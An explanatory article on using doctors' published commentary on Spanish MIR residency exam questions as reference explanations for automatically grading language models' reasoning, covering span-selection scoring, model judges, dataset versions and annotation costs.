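# Using the explanations published with exam answers to check AI models' answers automatically

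## What exam explanations offer as a check on model answers

Researchers often test AI language models on exams written for people. Multiple-choice exams suit this purpose because a program can mark them by comparing the model's choices with the official answers. The score doesn't assess the model's reasons for its choices. For some exams, however, experts also publish explanations of why the right option is right and often why the others are wrong, mainly to help students prepare for the next exam. Researchers have started to use these explanations to check a model's reasons automatically. Most of this work concerns medical exams, especially the Spanish exam that decides which doctors train in which specialty.

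### One question and its parts

A typical question from the Spanish exam, which Goenaga, Atutxa and colleagues (2023), in *Explanatory Argument Extraction of Correct Answers in Resident Medical Exams*, give in English translation, concerns a woman with a lump in her breast. It has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | A 30-year-old woman has recently noticed a lump in her right breast. Her grandmother had breast cancer. The doctor feels a 2.5 cm nodule with regular borders. The woman has never had a breast scan. |
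| Question | Which answer is correct? |
| Options | (1) Request an ultrasound, given her age. (2) Order a mammogram, as the "gold standard" test. (3) Order an MRI, given her age and family history. (4) Tell her it is probably a cyst and see her again in 6 to 12 months. |
| Commentary | The lump looks benign. Which scan to use depends on age, on what the doctor suspects and on the time since the last examination. Under 35, doctors start with ultrasound and add a mammogram if something points to cancer. They keep MRI for women with a BRCA mutation, breast implants or certain earlier treatments. A new lump that the doctor can feel, in a woman with no earlier scans, calls for an ultrasound and not for a check-up months later. |
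| Passage that explains the correct option | The sentence about patients under 35. |

The commentary supports option 1. The three wrong options are the *distractors*. *Commentary* here means everything the expert wrote about one question, whether it covers one option or all of them. The part that argues for or against a particular option is a *reference explanation* when someone uses it as the standard for scoring. Goenaga and colleagues marked where the explanation of the correct option begins and ends. A continuous stretch of text marked this way is a *span*, and the one in this example is 24 words long.

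The doctor who wrote this commentary never refers to an option by number. A reader has to work out that the remark about MRI rules out option 3 and that the closing remark rules out option 4. The closing remark also supports ultrasound but is outside the marked span, so even in a six-sentence commentary, somebody had to decide which sentence counts as *the* reason.

### The Spanish residency exam

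Medical graduates who want to train as specialists in Spain must sit the MIR (*Médico Interno Residente*, or resident physician) exam. The system dates from 1978, and its main purpose is to allocate training places, according to García-Guerrero et al. (2024). The rules for the exam of 23 January 2027 are in the health ministry's official call, *Orden SND/854/2026, de 4 de agosto* (Ministerio de Sanidad, 2026). There are 9,676 places for medical graduates, and the exam has 200 questions plus 10 in reserve, each with four options and one correct answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports five options per question up to the 2014 exam and four since.

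The *answer key* is the official list of correct options. A seven-member commission approves it, and the ministry publishes a provisional version within five working days of the exam. Challenges are accepted for the next three working days. The commission can then change an answer or annul a question before settling the final key.

The commentary is unofficial. Much of it comes from CasiMedicos, a community of medical professionals who explain the questions voluntarily and for free. A private academy, MIR Asturias, also publishes commented exams for its students. These writers sometimes disagree with the commission. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used 123 commented questions, and the doctor's answer differed from the key on 15 of them.

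### What the answer key leaves out

For the woman with the lump, the answer key only lets a program check whether the model marked option 1. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model marks it and explains: "Her grandmother had breast cancer, and ultrasound is the best scan for women with an inherited risk." The model gets its point, but the reason is wrong. According to the commentary, ultrasound is the right choice because of her age, and doctors reserve MRI for certain groups, including women with a BRCA mutation, which runs in families and raises the risk of breast cancer. The model's rule happens to give the right answer for this patient, but it would pick the wrong scan for a patient who carries the mutation.

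A model can also answer correctly without having any reason for its choice, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

Real models produce answers like the invented one. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues describe a question about a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen and rounded, a sign that doctors call clubbing. MedGemma-27B, a model tuned for medicine, correctly chose lung cancer as the most plausible cause. But it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the ground that fibrosis does not usually occur with clubbing, when fibrosis is a classic cause. The doctor who wrote the commentary rejected fibrosis because other conditions can cause clubbing too, but not so suddenly. Across the four models in the study, between 13 and 38% of correct answers included at least one distractor that the model rejected for an unsound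 reason. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic grader whose work no physician has checked, and the researchers found a mistake in its grading. But even the lower figure is too large to ignore if students or doctors are going to read the explanations.

### Why grading reasons normally takes an expert

A reader has to know some medicine to see that the sentence about fibrosis is false. The sentence is short and confident, and it supports the right answer. Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri (2024), who built the *MedExpQA* benchmark on the CasiMedicos commentary, warn that language models often produce false statements that look plausible to people outside medicine. A reader without medical knowledge would therefore tend to accept these plausible but false explanations, which most need to be caught.

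Experts can evaluate the reasoning behind a model's answers without reference explanations by reading what the model wrote. Rheumatologists have already rated models' reasoning on the rheumatology questions of the MIR, so Alonso and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can evaluate such reasoning without reference explanations. However, a benchmark without them lacks a standard that a program can apply.

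A doctor's ratings apply only to the texts that doctor read, so expert evaluation has to be repeated for every new model, and for an old model given a different prompt. Goenaga and colleagues call this kind of evaluation costly without giving a figure, but their experiments allow a rough estimate. They tried twelve models in many configurations, which produced about 400 results. The smaller of their two test sets has a little under 90 questions. If a doctor needed two minutes to judge each output, reading all the outputs for a test set of that size would take about 1,200 hours, or some 30 weeks of full-time work. The two minutes are a guess, and probably a low one for explanations that a model writes freely. The estimate also assumes one doctor per output, although a careful study would use two because doctors do not always agree.

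### Two ways to check by machine

One way is to have the model find the expert's reason through *span selection*, also called extractive question answering. The model receives the case, the question and the full commentary, and has to return the span that explains the correct option. For the woman with the lump, it should pick out the sentence about patients under 35 and leave out the remarks about MRI and check-ups. A program then compares the model's span with the marked reference span. *Exact match* is the share of questions on which the two are identical. *Word-overlap F1* gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the model's span that also occur in the reference span) and recall (the share of words in the reference span that the model recovered). This comparison requires no medical judgement, so the same two spans always get the same score.

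The drawback of this simplicity is that the model explains nothing itself. It has to tell apart reasons an expert has already written, which is closer to reading comprehension than to diagnosis. The explanation may also contain a *giveaway cue*, which is wording that reveals the right option without any reasoning. For example, the MIR Asturias commentary on a kidney case has "answer 4 correct" in brackets right after the key sentence. A model that has learned to look for the word "correct" can find the passage without understanding anything about kidneys.

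The other way is to have the model write its own explanation and compare it with the expert's. Counting shared words with a program is a poor way to compare them, because sound explanations can differ greatly in wording. For example, a model might justify starting with ultrasound by writing that young women tend to have dense breast tissue, in which a mammogram misses more. That reason is sound but shares almost no words with the doctor's sentence about patients under 35. Researchers therefore often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's text, to make the comparison. When the judge is also given the reference explanation, the method is called *reference-based judging*. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave their judge the question, the options, the key, the doctor's text about one option, and the model's reason for accepting or rejecting that option. The judge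 then had to classify the model's reason as the same as the doctor's, different but sound, or wrong.

Having a model judge compare an answer with the doctor's explanation comes much nearer to what a user of the model would want to know, because it assesses the reasons the model produced. It also adds a source of error. Counting words is crude but predictable, whereas a model judge can misread a sentence. The doctor's text helps because the judge does not have to rely only on what it has learned about medicine. But the text is of limited use when the judge has to recognise a sound reason that the doctor did not mention.

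### What "without new expert annotation" promises

Goenaga and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to evaluate models "without resorting to costly manual evaluation by medical experts". This means only that no expert has to read each new model's output once the data are ready. Anyone can then run another model on the same questions and get a score the same day.

Automatic checking still requires people to prepare the material. Doctors had to write the commentary, which is free to the benchmark's builders only because volunteers gave their time or an academy had already paid. Marking the spans also took 160 hours. That is a small fraction of the 1,200 hours estimated above, and it does not grow with the number of models, so the saving depends on reusing the benchmark. For a team that wants to examine one model once, on 90 questions, asking a doctor to read the answers may well take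 less work than building a benchmark.

Checking answers against published explanations still requires some expert work, because somebody has to establish how accurate the model judge is. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues say that physicians' ratings of a blind sample would make their results more reliable. Rating a sample is far less work than reading every answer from every model.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

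Both checks compare a text with what an expert wrote, so they can measure whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. An explanation is *plausible* if an expert finds it convincing or if it matches what an expert wrote. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. MIR questions and their answers have been public for years, so the question about the lump may have been in a model's training data, and the model may have simply memorized that the answer is option 1. If it then writes that doctors start with ultrasound in patients under 35, its explanation is plausible and would get full marks in a comparison with the commentary, but it is not faithful because the rule about age played no part in the choice. The invented answer about the grandmother could be the opposite case. If the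 model really did pick ultrasound because of the family history, its explanation is faithful but medically wrong.

The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most to someone who wants to predict what a model will do with the next patient. A student can learn the rule about age from a plausible explanation, wherever it came from, but the explanation is weaker evidence that the model will apply that rule to a woman of 60. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues note that a model's explanations do not necessarily reflect the process behind its answer. A better reference text would not reveal that process, because the doctor's commentary contains information about breast lumps and none about the model. Testing for faithfulness takes experiments on the model itself, such as changing a detail of the case and seeing whether the answer changes.

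## Choosing and preparing the explanations

Both kinds of check treat the published commentary as correct. If the doctor made a mistake, or wrote nothing about the option at issue, a model can lose marks for a sound answer. A team building such a benchmark has to choose its source carefully and then turn web pages written for students into data a program can use.

### What a source needs

The explanations should come from experts whose qualifications a user can check, and they should also cover the wrong options. If they give only the reason for the right option, span selection becomes too easy, and a model judge has no expert text on why the other options are wrong. The expert's answer has to agree with the official key, or the reference explanation will support an option that the benchmark counts as wrong. The builders also need permission to share the text, because other researchers need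 it to rerun the test.

The comments also have to be about the question, not about one candidate's answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces two Thai bar examiners' comments on the same essay. One objected that the essay left out Section 1023/1, "the decisive provision", while the other thought the section was implicit and accepted the reasoning. Comments like these help to show whether a model judge marks as a human examiner would, but they can't serve as the reference explanation for a new essay. Experts can also disagree, as these two did, about how much a good reason has to spell out, and a benchmark with one commentary per question doesn't show that disagreement.

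### Why the Med-PaLM team rejected existing explanations

Medical questions with reference explanations were already available in 2022, when Google researchers were building Med-PaLM, a language model for medicine. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) tested their models on seven collections of medical questions, four of which came with long reference answers or explanations. One of these, MedMCQA, has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, far more than any Spanish collection. The team used the questions but not the explanations.

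The reference answers came from inconsistent sources, often automated tools or people who weren't clinicians, such as librarians. Nobody had designed them as a complete standard for judging long answers. The team also distrusted automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and thought medicine needed human raters because mistakes can hurt people. They therefore asked clinicians to write new answers to some of the questions.

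Doctors wrote all the commentary in the Spanish datasets, which addresses the complaint about authorship. *CasiMedicos-Arg* (Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the Med-PaLM team's objection in arguing that the field needs a new dataset. Span selection also avoids part of the problem with BLEU, because the model copies from the doctor's text and can't lose marks for using different words.

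The complaint about purpose still applies, because doctors comment on the MIR to help students pass it and can stop writing once they have said enough to choose an option. Doctors also make mistakes. When Singhal and colleagues had a panel of clinicians rate answers written by other clinicians, the panel found 92.9% in line with the scientific consensus and 6.5% potentially harmful. Those answers were to questions that patients might ask, so the figures don't carry over directly to exam commentary, but a builder should expect some errors in any text that only one doctor has looked at.

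### CasiMedicos and MIR Asturias

Goenaga and colleagues worked with both Spanish sources, which differ in almost every respect that matters to a builder.

| | CasiMedicos | MIR Asturias |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Volunteer doctors | Specialist doctors, for a private academy |
| Exam years | 2011–2014, 2016, 2018–2022 | 2010, 2012–2020 |
| Commented questions | 1,561 | 2,243 collected, 1,971 in the published statistics |
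| Questions with a clinical case | 575 | 778 |
| Average length of an entry with a case | 185 words | About 250 words |
| Coverage of each exam | Some questions | All questions |
| Style | Varies with the writer | Regular, often naming the option under discussion |
| Permission to share | Yes, for research | None |

Apart from the problem of permission, MIR Asturias looks like the better source. Specialists wrote it, it covers every question, and an annotator can often tell easily which option a remark is about. A model often can too, which turns out to be a problem. The academy had put the ten books on its website, but that doesn't give anyone else the right to redistribute them. The researchers contacted the academy repeatedly without success. They could report scores on MIR Asturias, but nobody can download their annotated version to check those scores.

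CasiMedicos let the researchers share its commentary. The public version, the *Antidote CasiMedicos Dataset*, has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows any reuse, including commercial reuse, as long as the user gives credit. However, the researchers thank CasiMedicos for permission to share the data "for research purposes", which sounds narrower. It would be safer for a company to ask CasiMedicos before building a product on the text.

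The volunteers are doctors, but a user of the dataset can't tell which doctor wrote what. The dataset's documentation lists fields for the exam year, specialty, options and commentary, but none for the author. A commentary on a heart question could come from a cardiologist or from a resident in another field. One writer mentions being a psychiatry resident. Recording each author's specialty and seniority when collecting new commentary takes almost no effort and lets users check whether residents' explanations are less reliable.

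Other texts also contain explanations like those in exam commentary. In *HiTZ@Antidote*, Agerri, Alonso and colleagues (2023) also prepared 244 cases from books that the Andalusian Society of Infectious Diseases publishes for residents. These cases come from a professional society and also include arguments against the alternative diagnoses, but they cover only one specialty.

### Why CasiMedicos comes in four sizes

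Two papers that use "CasiMedicos" may be using different sets of questions. HiTZ, the research centre at the University of the Basque Country that has done most of this work, has published one version for span selection and another that covers every option. Two more versions appear in papers.

| Questions | Version | What annotators marked |
|---|---|---|
| 575 | Experiments by Goenaga and colleagues | The reason for the correct option |
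| 579 | Span-selection file from HiTZ | The reason for the correct option |
| 622 | *Antidote CasiMedicos Dataset* | The reason for each option, where the doctor gave one |
| 558 | Argument dataset by Sviridova and colleagues | Claims, evidence and the links between them |

Only the smallest case count, 558, has a documented basis. Sviridova and colleagues reached it by excluding 64 of the 622 cases. Some of the excluded cases had no explanation from a doctor, and others were confusing to label because they asked which diagnosis or treatment was wrong.

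The file with 579 questions probably also comes from the 622. The larger set has 434 questions for training, 63 for validation and 125 for testing, and the smaller one has 404, 56 and 119, as if 43 questions had been removed and the rest left in place. A likely reason is that span selection needs a passage about the correct option, and some commentaries have none. According to Alonso and colleagues, around 5% lack one, or about 31 questions, which would account for most of the gap.

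The 575 questions are harder to trace. Goenaga and colleagues list exams from 2011 to 2013 that aren't in Agerri and colleagues' list for the 622, which includes a 2005 exam that Goenaga and colleagues don't list. The difference between 575 and 579 is small, but the test sets also differ in size. Goenaga and colleagues set aside 15% of their questions for testing, which is fewer than 90, while the downloadable file has 119. A new model's score on that file therefore isn't directly comparable with the scores in their paper.

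### From web page to data

The first step is to collect the commentary and match each question to the answer key. Exam years can cause mistakes in matching because the health ministry names an exam after the year of its call, although candidates sit it early in the following year. The "2025" exam, for example, took place on 24 January 2026. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues follow the ministry and list the exams of 2015 and 2017–2021 as the sources of their commented questions. Goenaga and colleagues include 2016 and 2018–2022 among theirs. These years are each one later, so they probably refer to the same exams. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues matched questions to keys by their text, which avoids errors from inconsistent year labels.

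Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues took the answers from two places, the tables that CasiMedicos publishes and *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025), a dataset of over 12,000 questions from ten years of Spanish healthcare exams. The two sources had 773 questions in common and disagreed on 43 of them, 30 of which were in the 2017 exam. The models' answers also suggested a problem with that year. When all four models gave the same answer, it matched the 2017 key only 36% of the time, compared with 85 to 93% in every other year. Random guessing would match about 25% of the time, so a large part of the 2017 key must have been attached to the wrong questions or options. The researchers blame parsing issues and left the 2017 exam out of their accuracy results.

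They did keep it in their analysis of the doctors' commentary. This matters because some of the 15 questions on which the doctor's answer differed from the key may reflect errors in the key rather than disagreements between a doctor and the examining commission. The researchers excluded all 15 from grading, which is safe in either case. But 15 out of 123 is not a reliable measure of how often CasiMedicos doctors get the answer wrong. A new builder can avoid much of this trouble by taking the answers from the ministry's final key, and can also repeat the check with several models, which costs very little.

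The next step is to exclude unsuitable questions. A question that the commission annulled has no valid answer to explain, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues dropped all of these. Goenaga and colleagues recorded which questions were annulled, but the public dataset's documentation lists no field for this, so users have to look it up. Questions with an image have to be excluded if the model can only read text. Goenaga and colleagues also dropped general-knowledge questions, which have neither an image nor a patient. Dropping the image and general-knowledge questions removed more than 60% of the CasiMedicos material. Excluding the general-knowledge questions was a choice about what to test, and a team that wants to test factual knowledge could keep them.

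Annotators then marked where the relevant explanation began and ended. They preferred whole sentences or subordinate clauses to shorter pieces, to keep each span grammatically complete. In the version with 622 questions, they did this for every option. For each one, the file records whether the doctor explained it and, if so, the positions of the explanation's first and last characters. Recording that an explanation is missing lets a program skip that option instead of marking the model down for it.

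A program can randomly assign questions to the training, validation and test sets, but somebody should check the split. Alonso and colleagues checked whether the correct option was in the same position too often, since a model could exploit that. Option 3 was correct most often, but the distribution was fairly even. A team that combines CasiMedicos with MIR Asturias also has to look for questions that occur in both, such as the kidney case whose MIR Asturias commentary contains "answer 4 correct". Otherwise, one doctor's explanation of a case could be in the training set and another's in the test set, which would make the test easier than it looks.

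Translation, the last step, changes the position of every span, because the same sentence starts at a different character in each language. The Basque group translated the Spanish text automatically into English, French and Italian, and people revised the result. For the argument dataset, Sviridova and colleagues had English-speaking annotators mark the English version. A program then matched words across the languages and copied the marks to the other versions, including the original Spanish. It regularly missed the article at the start of a span and sometimes marked only half of a passage. The researchers corrected the common errors with another program, and native speakers checked the rest. Using the language the doctor wrote in is simpler, unless there is a particular reason to test in another.

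### Questions that ask for the false statement

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues report that about a fifth of MIR questions ask the candidate to find the false option. The correct answer to these questions is a false statement, rather than a true one as in ordinary questions, so a careless annotator or program will mark the wrong passage.

Alonso and colleagues give an example question about a 30-year-old man with raised purplish spots on his shins and blood in his urine. The doctor suspects IgA nephropathy, a disease in which the antibody IgA builds up in the kidneys. The question asks which statement about the disease is false.

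| Option | Is the statement true? | Is it the option to mark? |
|---|---|---|
| (1) IgA in the blood is high in 20 to 50% of cases | Yes | No |
| (2) A kidney biopsy typically shows deposits of IgA | Yes | No |
| (3) Patients often lose very large amounts of protein in their urine | No | Yes |
| (4) It counts as benign, since less than a third of patients progress to kidney failure | Yes | No |
| (5) A skin biopsy gives the diagnosis in up to half of cases | Yes | No |

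In one question, the commentary on option 3 begins "This option is false", but it explains the correct answer, and Alonso and colleagues labelled it that way. Explanations from MIR Asturias can be even more confusing. In a question about a man with severe diarrhoea, the writer put "correct" after three options and "incorrect" after the one the candidate had to mark. Goenaga and colleagues rightly chose the passage that ends with "incorrect".

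The solution is to store the two columns of the table separately, along with a note that the question asks for a false statement. "Correct" and "incorrect" then never have two meanings at once. Asking a model about each option requires the same care. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had their models state whether each option was "the one to mark", which means the same thing whether the question asks for a true or a false statement.

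Sviridova and colleagues removed questions of this kind instead. Their annotators recorded which evidence supports a claim and which attacks it, and in these questions the evidence attacks the correct answer. A fifth of the 622 questions would be about 124, but they removed only 64 for all reasons combined. Unless such questions are much rarer among those with a clinical case, some must still be in the dataset.

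### What the marking cost

Goenaga and colleagues spent 160 hours on marking, which they report doing by hand. If those hours cover both sources, which have 1,353 clinical cases between them, the work took about seven minutes per case. In their description of the dataset, they don't identify the annotators or say whether any had medical training or how often two people chose the same span.

That last omission matters because the choice is often debatable, as with the closing sentence of the commentary on the breast lump. The nearest evidence comes from Sviridova and colleagues, who measured agreement between their annotators on 100 randomly chosen cases using F1, where 1 means complete agreement. The average was 0.880 when counted word by word, but only 0.669 when counted by whole passages. The annotators mostly highlighted the same text but often disagreed about where a passage started or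 ended, or what to call it. They were looking for claims, evidence, diseases and treatments rather than the reason for an option, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that exact match is a harsh measure, because a second human annotator would often fail it too.

Marking the explanations once saves time overall only if a team tests enough models. At the earlier guess of two minutes per output, a doctor needs three hours to read one model's answers to 90 questions, so 160 hours of marking saves time only after more than 50 models or configurations. But most of those hours went into training data, which Goenaga and colleagues needed because their models had to learn the task from examples. Many current models can follow instructions without such training, so a new team may only have to mark the test questions. At seven minutes each, 90 questions take ten and a half hours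 to mark, which saves time overall from the fourth model onward. If the team also marked the reasons for the wrong options, it would have up to four or five passages to find per question and would need to test more models before saving time.

### Defects in the commentary

Careful marking can't supply a reason that the doctor never wrote. Alonso and colleagues looked at how much of each question the CasiMedicos doctors had explained. Besides the 5% or so of commentaries that never explicitly explain the correct option, about a fifth discuss nothing else. Only 26.7% cover every option. (Alonso and colleagues give 20.5% for the commentaries that discuss only the correct option, but this seems to be a plain average of the three parts of the dataset. Taking their sizes into account gives about 19%.)

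These gaps affect the two kinds of check differently. In span selection, a question whose commentary discusses only the correct option inflates the score, because the whole text is the right span and a model can get full marks by returning everything it was given. Such questions are useless when a model judge has to grade the reasons for rejecting distractors, because there is no expert text on the distractors.

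Some commentaries contain hardly any medicine. The psychiatry resident mentioned above gives no reason for the answer, but calls the question simple, describes the patient in a sentence, wishes the exam asked harder psychiatry questions, and congratulates students on the seconds they saved by marking the fourth option. The Spanish commentaries range from 9 to 982 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the shortest leave little room for an argument. Alonso and colleagues also warn that the commentaries did not always get a second review of the kind usual for textbooks.

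Even proper explanations often leave out the evidence. Sviridova and colleagues distinguish claims, which include conclusions and general medical knowledge, from premises, which are observed facts about the patient. They counted 3,003 claims and only 470 premises in the doctors' explanations. Doctors often write that the symptoms fit a disease without listing them, because the reader has just seen the case. This is fine for a student, but if a model names the relevant symptoms, a grader that checks for a close match may have nothing in the doctor's text to compare them with.

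Alonso and colleagues kept the defective commentaries, partly to study later how models handle them. That makes sense in their experiments, where the model uses the commentary as a source of information, but much less sense when the commentary is the grading standard, because a model then loses marks for what the doctor left out. Someone building the test can label these questions and keep them in the file but leave them out of the score.

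Strict filtering leaves few questions. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues required commentary on at least two options and a doctor's answer that matched the answer key, which left 108 questions. With that many, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction, so the test can distinguish a good model from a poor one but not two models of similar quality.

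## Turning the commentary into a span-selection test

Once annotators have marked the doctors' reasons, the questions need a format that lets a program give them to a model and score its answers. Goenaga and colleagues used the format of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Many models and programs can already handle this format. But most answers in SQuAD are names, numbers or short phrases, and its scoring rules work differently when the answer is a doctor's argument.

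### From exam question to SQuAD entry

A SQuAD entry has a *context* (the text to search), a *question*, and an *answer* (the reference span and the position of its first character). In HiTZ's published file, the doctor's commentary is the context, the case and the exam question together are the question, and the marked passage is the answer. For the woman with the breast lump, the answer starts at position 291 in the English translation, because 291 characters come before the sentence about patients under 35.

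In this entry, the model reads about the lump, then the instruction "Mark the correct answer", and has to find the doctor's reason without seeing the four answer options. Goenaga and colleagues also tried adding the options to the question and moving the case into the context. In their names for these arrangements, C stands for the clinical case, Q for the question, P for the possible answers and E for the doctor's explanations, and # separates the question field from the context field.

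| Arrangement | Question field | Context field | Average F1 on CasiMedicos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQ#E | Case and question | Commentary | 67.7 |
| CQP#E | Case, question and options | Commentary | 66.9 |
| Q#CE | Question | Case and commentary | 64.5 |
| QP#CE | Question and options | Case and commentary | 63.5 |

The averages are calculated from the published scores and cover twelve models, each with four kinds of training. Two of the models have identical Q#CE scores, probably because of a copying error, so the third average may be slightly off. In every arrangement, the model is not told which option is correct.

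Moving the case into the context lowers the score by about three points, probably because the model then has more text to search and the added text never contains the answer.

It is more surprising that the options don't help, since a person would want to see them. One possible reason is that the researchers limited the input to 384 tokens. According to Alonso and colleagues, the Spanish case and question average 140 tokens, the commentary 174 and the options 77, so an average question fits without the options (314 tokens) but not with them (391). These counts are only a rough guide, because different models split text into tokens differently. Another possible reason is that the models never compared the commentary with the options, and instead picked out phrases that doctors use when they recommend something. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Current models accept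 much longer inputs, so a new team can include the options without losing any text, and should, because "Mark the correct answer" is unclear without them.

### How an encoder picks a span

All twelve models were *encoders*. An encoder reads its whole input at once and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. It doesn't generate text. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the best-known encoder, describes the usual way to make an encoder select a span. Training adds two more vectors, one for starts and one for ends. A token's start score is the dot product of its vector and the start vector, and its end score is the dot product of its vector and the end vector. The score of a span is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last token. The program compares all the spans that don't end before they start and returns the one with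 the highest score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads the commentary on the breast lump and gives the first word of the sentence about patients under 35 a start score of 5. The first word of the next sentence, about MRI, gets 3. The last words of the two sentences get end scores of 4 and 4.5. The correct sentence then has a total of 9, and the sentence about MRI has 7.5. But the span covering both sentences has 9.5, so the model starts in the right place but also returns the irrelevant sentence about MRI, because its end score is half a point higher.

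Training gives no partial credit for such a near miss, so an end that is one word late counts as a mistake, just like one that is fifty words late. Training turns the start scores of all tokens into probabilities that add up to 1, does the same with the end scores, and adjusts the model to make the correct start and end more probable.

A model of this kind can also return only one continuous stretch of text. The commentary on the lump recommends ultrasound in the sentence about patients under 35 and again in the closing sentence, with the remark about MRI in between, so any span that contains both recommendations also contains the remark. *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (2019) deals with answers that are spread out like this. One solution is to have the model label each token as part of the answer or not. But that only helps if the annotators marked more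 than one passage, and in the span-selection version of CasiMedicos they marked only one.

### Scoring the returned span

Word-overlap F1 combines precision (shared words divided by the length of the returned span) and recall (shared words divided by the length of the reference span):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The preprint by Goenaga and colleagues has a misprint in this formula. Its denominator multiplies precision and recall instead of adding them, which would make every score 2. By hand, it is easier to double the number of shared words and divide by the combined length of the two spans, which gives the same result as the correct formula.

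The model in the invented example returned the 24-word reference sentence and the 16-word sentence about MRI. Its 40-word selection shares 24 words with the reference, so its precision is 24/40, or 0.60, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.75. The table also gives scores for other passages from the same commentary, using the English translation.

| Returned passage | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
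|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients under 35 (the reference) | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patients under 35, plus MRI | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| MRI only | 16 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Closing sentence only | 31 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Whole commentary | 122 | 24 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The sentence about MRI explains why option 3 is wrong, so a model that returns it has failed the task. It still gets an F1 of 0.30 because it shares the words "patients", "breast", "is", "for", "with" and "of" with the reference. The closing sentence recommends the right scan and gives a sound reason, but it scores lower because it is longer and most of the words it shares with the reference are just as common. Low F1 scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the model understood the commentary.

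The usual scoring program (NAVER's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* is a copy) first converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and articles. This hardly changes the scores in the table. With articles removed, the sentence about MRI gets 0.32 and the closing sentence 0.24. But the program's list contains only the English articles "a", "an" and "the". In Spanish text, it would remove the preposition "a" and leave in the common articles "el" and "la", which would count as shared words. A team that tests in Spanish should replace the list.

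Exact match uses the same clean-up. It gives no credit for a distractor's explanation, but also none for a sensible answer with slightly different boundaries. One CasiMedicos question concerns an 18-year-old with a kidney disease that disappeared after a month of corticosteroids. The marked passage stops mid-sentence, just before the doctor adds that 85 to 90% of cases resolve with this treatment. A model that included those last ten words would add a fact that supports the diagnosis, but would score 0 on exact match and 0.89 on F1.

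SQuAD reduces this problem by collecting several people's answers. Each question in its test set has at least three, and the model is scored against the one it matches best. *SQuAD* (2016) also reports human scores under these rules, with one person's answer counted as the prediction and the others as references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and most mismatches came from disagreement about whether to include inessential words. CasiMedicos has one reference span per question, so a model gets no credit for choosing a passage that a second annotator might have preferred. Having two or three people mark each test question would help with this. It would also show what score a careful human reader gets, which is needed to judge whether a model that scores 85 still has room to improve.

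### The results from 2023

The models that Goenaga and colleagues tested had between 110 million and 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some were multilingual and some Spanish only, and some had extra training on medical text. The researchers trained all of them on the CasiMedicos training questions. In three of the four training setups, they first trained the models on general Spanish questions from SQuAD-es (an automatic translation of SQuAD), SQAC (18,817 questions about Spanish texts), or both.

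XLM-RoBERTa-large, a general multilingual model and the largest of the twelve, achieved the best F1 on CasiMedicos (74.47) in the CQ#E arrangement after training on SQAC. Its exact match was 41%, so its F1 on the remaining questions must have averaged about 57. Many of its answers therefore overlapped with the right passage only in part, or shared common words with it.

Extra training on general questions helped. For each of the 48 combinations of model and arrangement, at least one of the three kinds of extra training gave a better F1 than none, with gains from under one point to 28. The best of three attempts often beats a single one by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an improvement in all 48 combinations. The benefit of any particular dataset is less certain. IXAes, a small Spanish model, did worse in the CQ#E arrangement after extra training on either dataset alone and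 slightly better after training on both.

Goenaga and colleagues point out that general multilingual models sometimes beat the medical ones, but this doesn't show that medical training is useless for finding medical explanations. They had no large medical model for Spanish, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from that of size. The smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa averaged 67.3 in the CQ#E arrangement, while the medical model eriBERTa averaged 68.9 with less than half as many parameters.

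The researchers describe the task as much more challenging than SQuAD because the answers are longer, averaging 32 words compared with 3.2. Longer answers give a model more chances to get a boundary wrong, but F1 penalises each mistake less. One extra word lowers the score of a 3-word answer to 0.86, but that of a 32-word answer only to 0.98.

HiTZ later published another model, described in the undated *mDeBERTa-base for Multilingual Correct Explanation Extraction in the Medical Domain*. HiTZ trained it on the English, French, Italian and Spanish versions together, and it labels each token as part of the explanation or not. Its F1 averages 74.64 over the four languages. An earlier Spanish-only version of the same base model reached at most 70.2. The later model may be better, but the two were tested on different questions, so the scores don't show how much the extra languages helped.

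A search found no results on this task from generative models of 2025 and 2026. In related work on the same commentary, Sviridova and colleagues had models label claims and evidence, and Alonso and colleagues gave models the commentary and asked them to answer the exam question, but neither task gives a span-selection score. The 2023 results are therefore useful mainly for judging the test itself. A current model could probably find the right sentence in most of these commentaries, and its score might then depend mostly on whether its selection starts and ends where the annotators' did.

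### The score for returning everything

A score of 74 out of 100 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that understands nothing could do fairly well by always returning the whole commentary. Its recall would always be 1, since the commentary contains every word of the reference span, and its precision would be the share of the commentary that the span takes up.

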